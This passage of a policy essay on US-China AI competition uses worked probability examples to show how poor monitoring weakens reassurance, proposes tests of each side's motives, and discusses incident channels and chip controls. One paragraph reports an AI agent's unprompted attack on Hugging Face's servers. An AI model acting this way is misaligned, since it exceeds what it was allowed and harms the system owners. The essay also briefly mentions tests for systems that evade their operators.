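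Private companies also do most frontier AI development. Amodei slowed development at Anthropic, and Sam Altman did the same at OpenAI. These decisions might have reassured Beijing if they had been American policy, but Trump was publicly playing down the need for a slowdown. Similarly, six Chinese companies might copy American models to save money, without instruction from the state. Leaders tend to overestimate how well other governments coordinate, so each side is likely to see a national plan in what the other's companies do for their own reasons.

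Restraint is especially hard to see. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot easily be counted as planes or missiles can, and that measurements of what a system can do are often wrong. Suppose both governments promise to keep the training of new models below some limit. An observer starts with a 50 percent belief that the rival is a security seeker, and thinks that 90 percent of security seekers and 30 percent of greedy states would keep the promise. With perfect monitoring, seeing it kept raises the estimate to

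0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent

If monitors catch only 40 percent of violations, 96 percent of security seekers and 72 percent of greedy states will appear to comply. Apparent compliance then raises the estimated probability that a rival is a security seeker to only 57 percent. Poor monitoring therefore makes even genuine restraint less reassuring, and a government that knows this has less reason to restrain itself.

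AI systems can also act without a government's orders. Huxiu lists an AI agent's unprompted attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have only hours to decide whether the United States had attacked them. The cargo ship shows the opposite danger, that an AI system's mistake can make another country look guilty.

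### What would separate the two readings

China's behavior would reveal the most about its motives if it caught up with the United States in AI. A country that is behind gives up little by asking everyone to accept limits. If 90 percent of security-seeking states and 80 percent of greedy ones would ask for limits while behind, the request raises a 50 percent estimate that China is a security seeker to only 53 percent. If 60 percent of security seekers but only 10 percent of greedy states would go on accepting binding limits after catching up, China's continued acceptance would raise the same 50 percent estimate to 86 percent.

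Other observations could help sooner.

| Event | Fits a mainly fearful China | Fits a mainly ambitious China |
|---|---|---|
| Washington guarantees a supply of some chips for several years | China buys them and spends less on replacing them | China buys them, keeps spending and demands better ones |
| A leading Chinese system fails dangerously | Beijing reports it before others find out | Beijing hides it or blames someone else |
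| China gains a military advantage from AI over a weaker neighbour | It leaves the dispute as it was | It presses its claims harder |

None of these tests would be conclusive. China might keep spending out of fear because it doubted the chip guarantee, and the doubt would be reasonable if a later president could cancel it. An embarrassed official might hide an accident even from Beijing. The test of how China would behave as an equal has a worse problem, since Washington would get the answer only after losing the lead that hawks want to keep.

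Chinese analysts can test the United States in a similar way, by watching whether Washington accepts rules that slow its own companies while it is ahead, and whether it uses its lead to demand concessions on unrelated matters. Trump's position in 2026 fails the first test. But a leader acting out of fear might fail it too, so Beijing would be wrong to treat this as proof of a plan to dominate.

### Reassurance that both readings allow

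A government that cannot tell whether its rival is greedy or afraid can still ask what it would lose by reassuring a greedy one. It would lose little by setting up a properly defined channel for reporting incidents. An article reposted by Wallstreetcn proposes common categories of risk, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and consequences for failing to report. Named officers and a yearly review would make the channel more like the Incidents at Sea agreement, which worked because captains knew exactly what it required. A greedy state could send false reports, but American officials could check them against their own intelligence.

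The two governments could also publish the understanding on military decisions in identical words that specify which decisions it covers. Nobody could fully verify it, but a shared text would reduce the risk of repeating the experience of the Basic Principles, when each side felt cheated by a promise it had understood differently. Frightened and ambitious governments both want control over their own weapons.

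The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in a Caixin commentary that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Sharing tests needs more care. Methods for detecting that a system is evading its operators would be fairly safe to exchange, but tests of whether a system can help build a biological weapon might teach the other side how to get that help.

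Some firm measures are less provocative than others. When American companies stop outsiders from copying their models, they protect their lead without taking anything from China. Denying China chips is more threatening because it also holds back ordinary Chinese businesses. A believer in the spiral model could fully support measures against copying, and a hawk should want them too.

Ending chip controls, or pausing American development without inspections, would be much harder to defend. The United States could lose its lead either way if China is greedy, and the evidence from 2026 is too thin to rule out greed. But Washington could keep the controls and say more about what they are for. Greer kept them off the agenda in September, according to Huxiu. If the United States wants them to change China's behaviour as well as slow its progress, Chinese leaders need to know what they would have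 to do for Washington to relax the controls. Trump and Xi could discuss this in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
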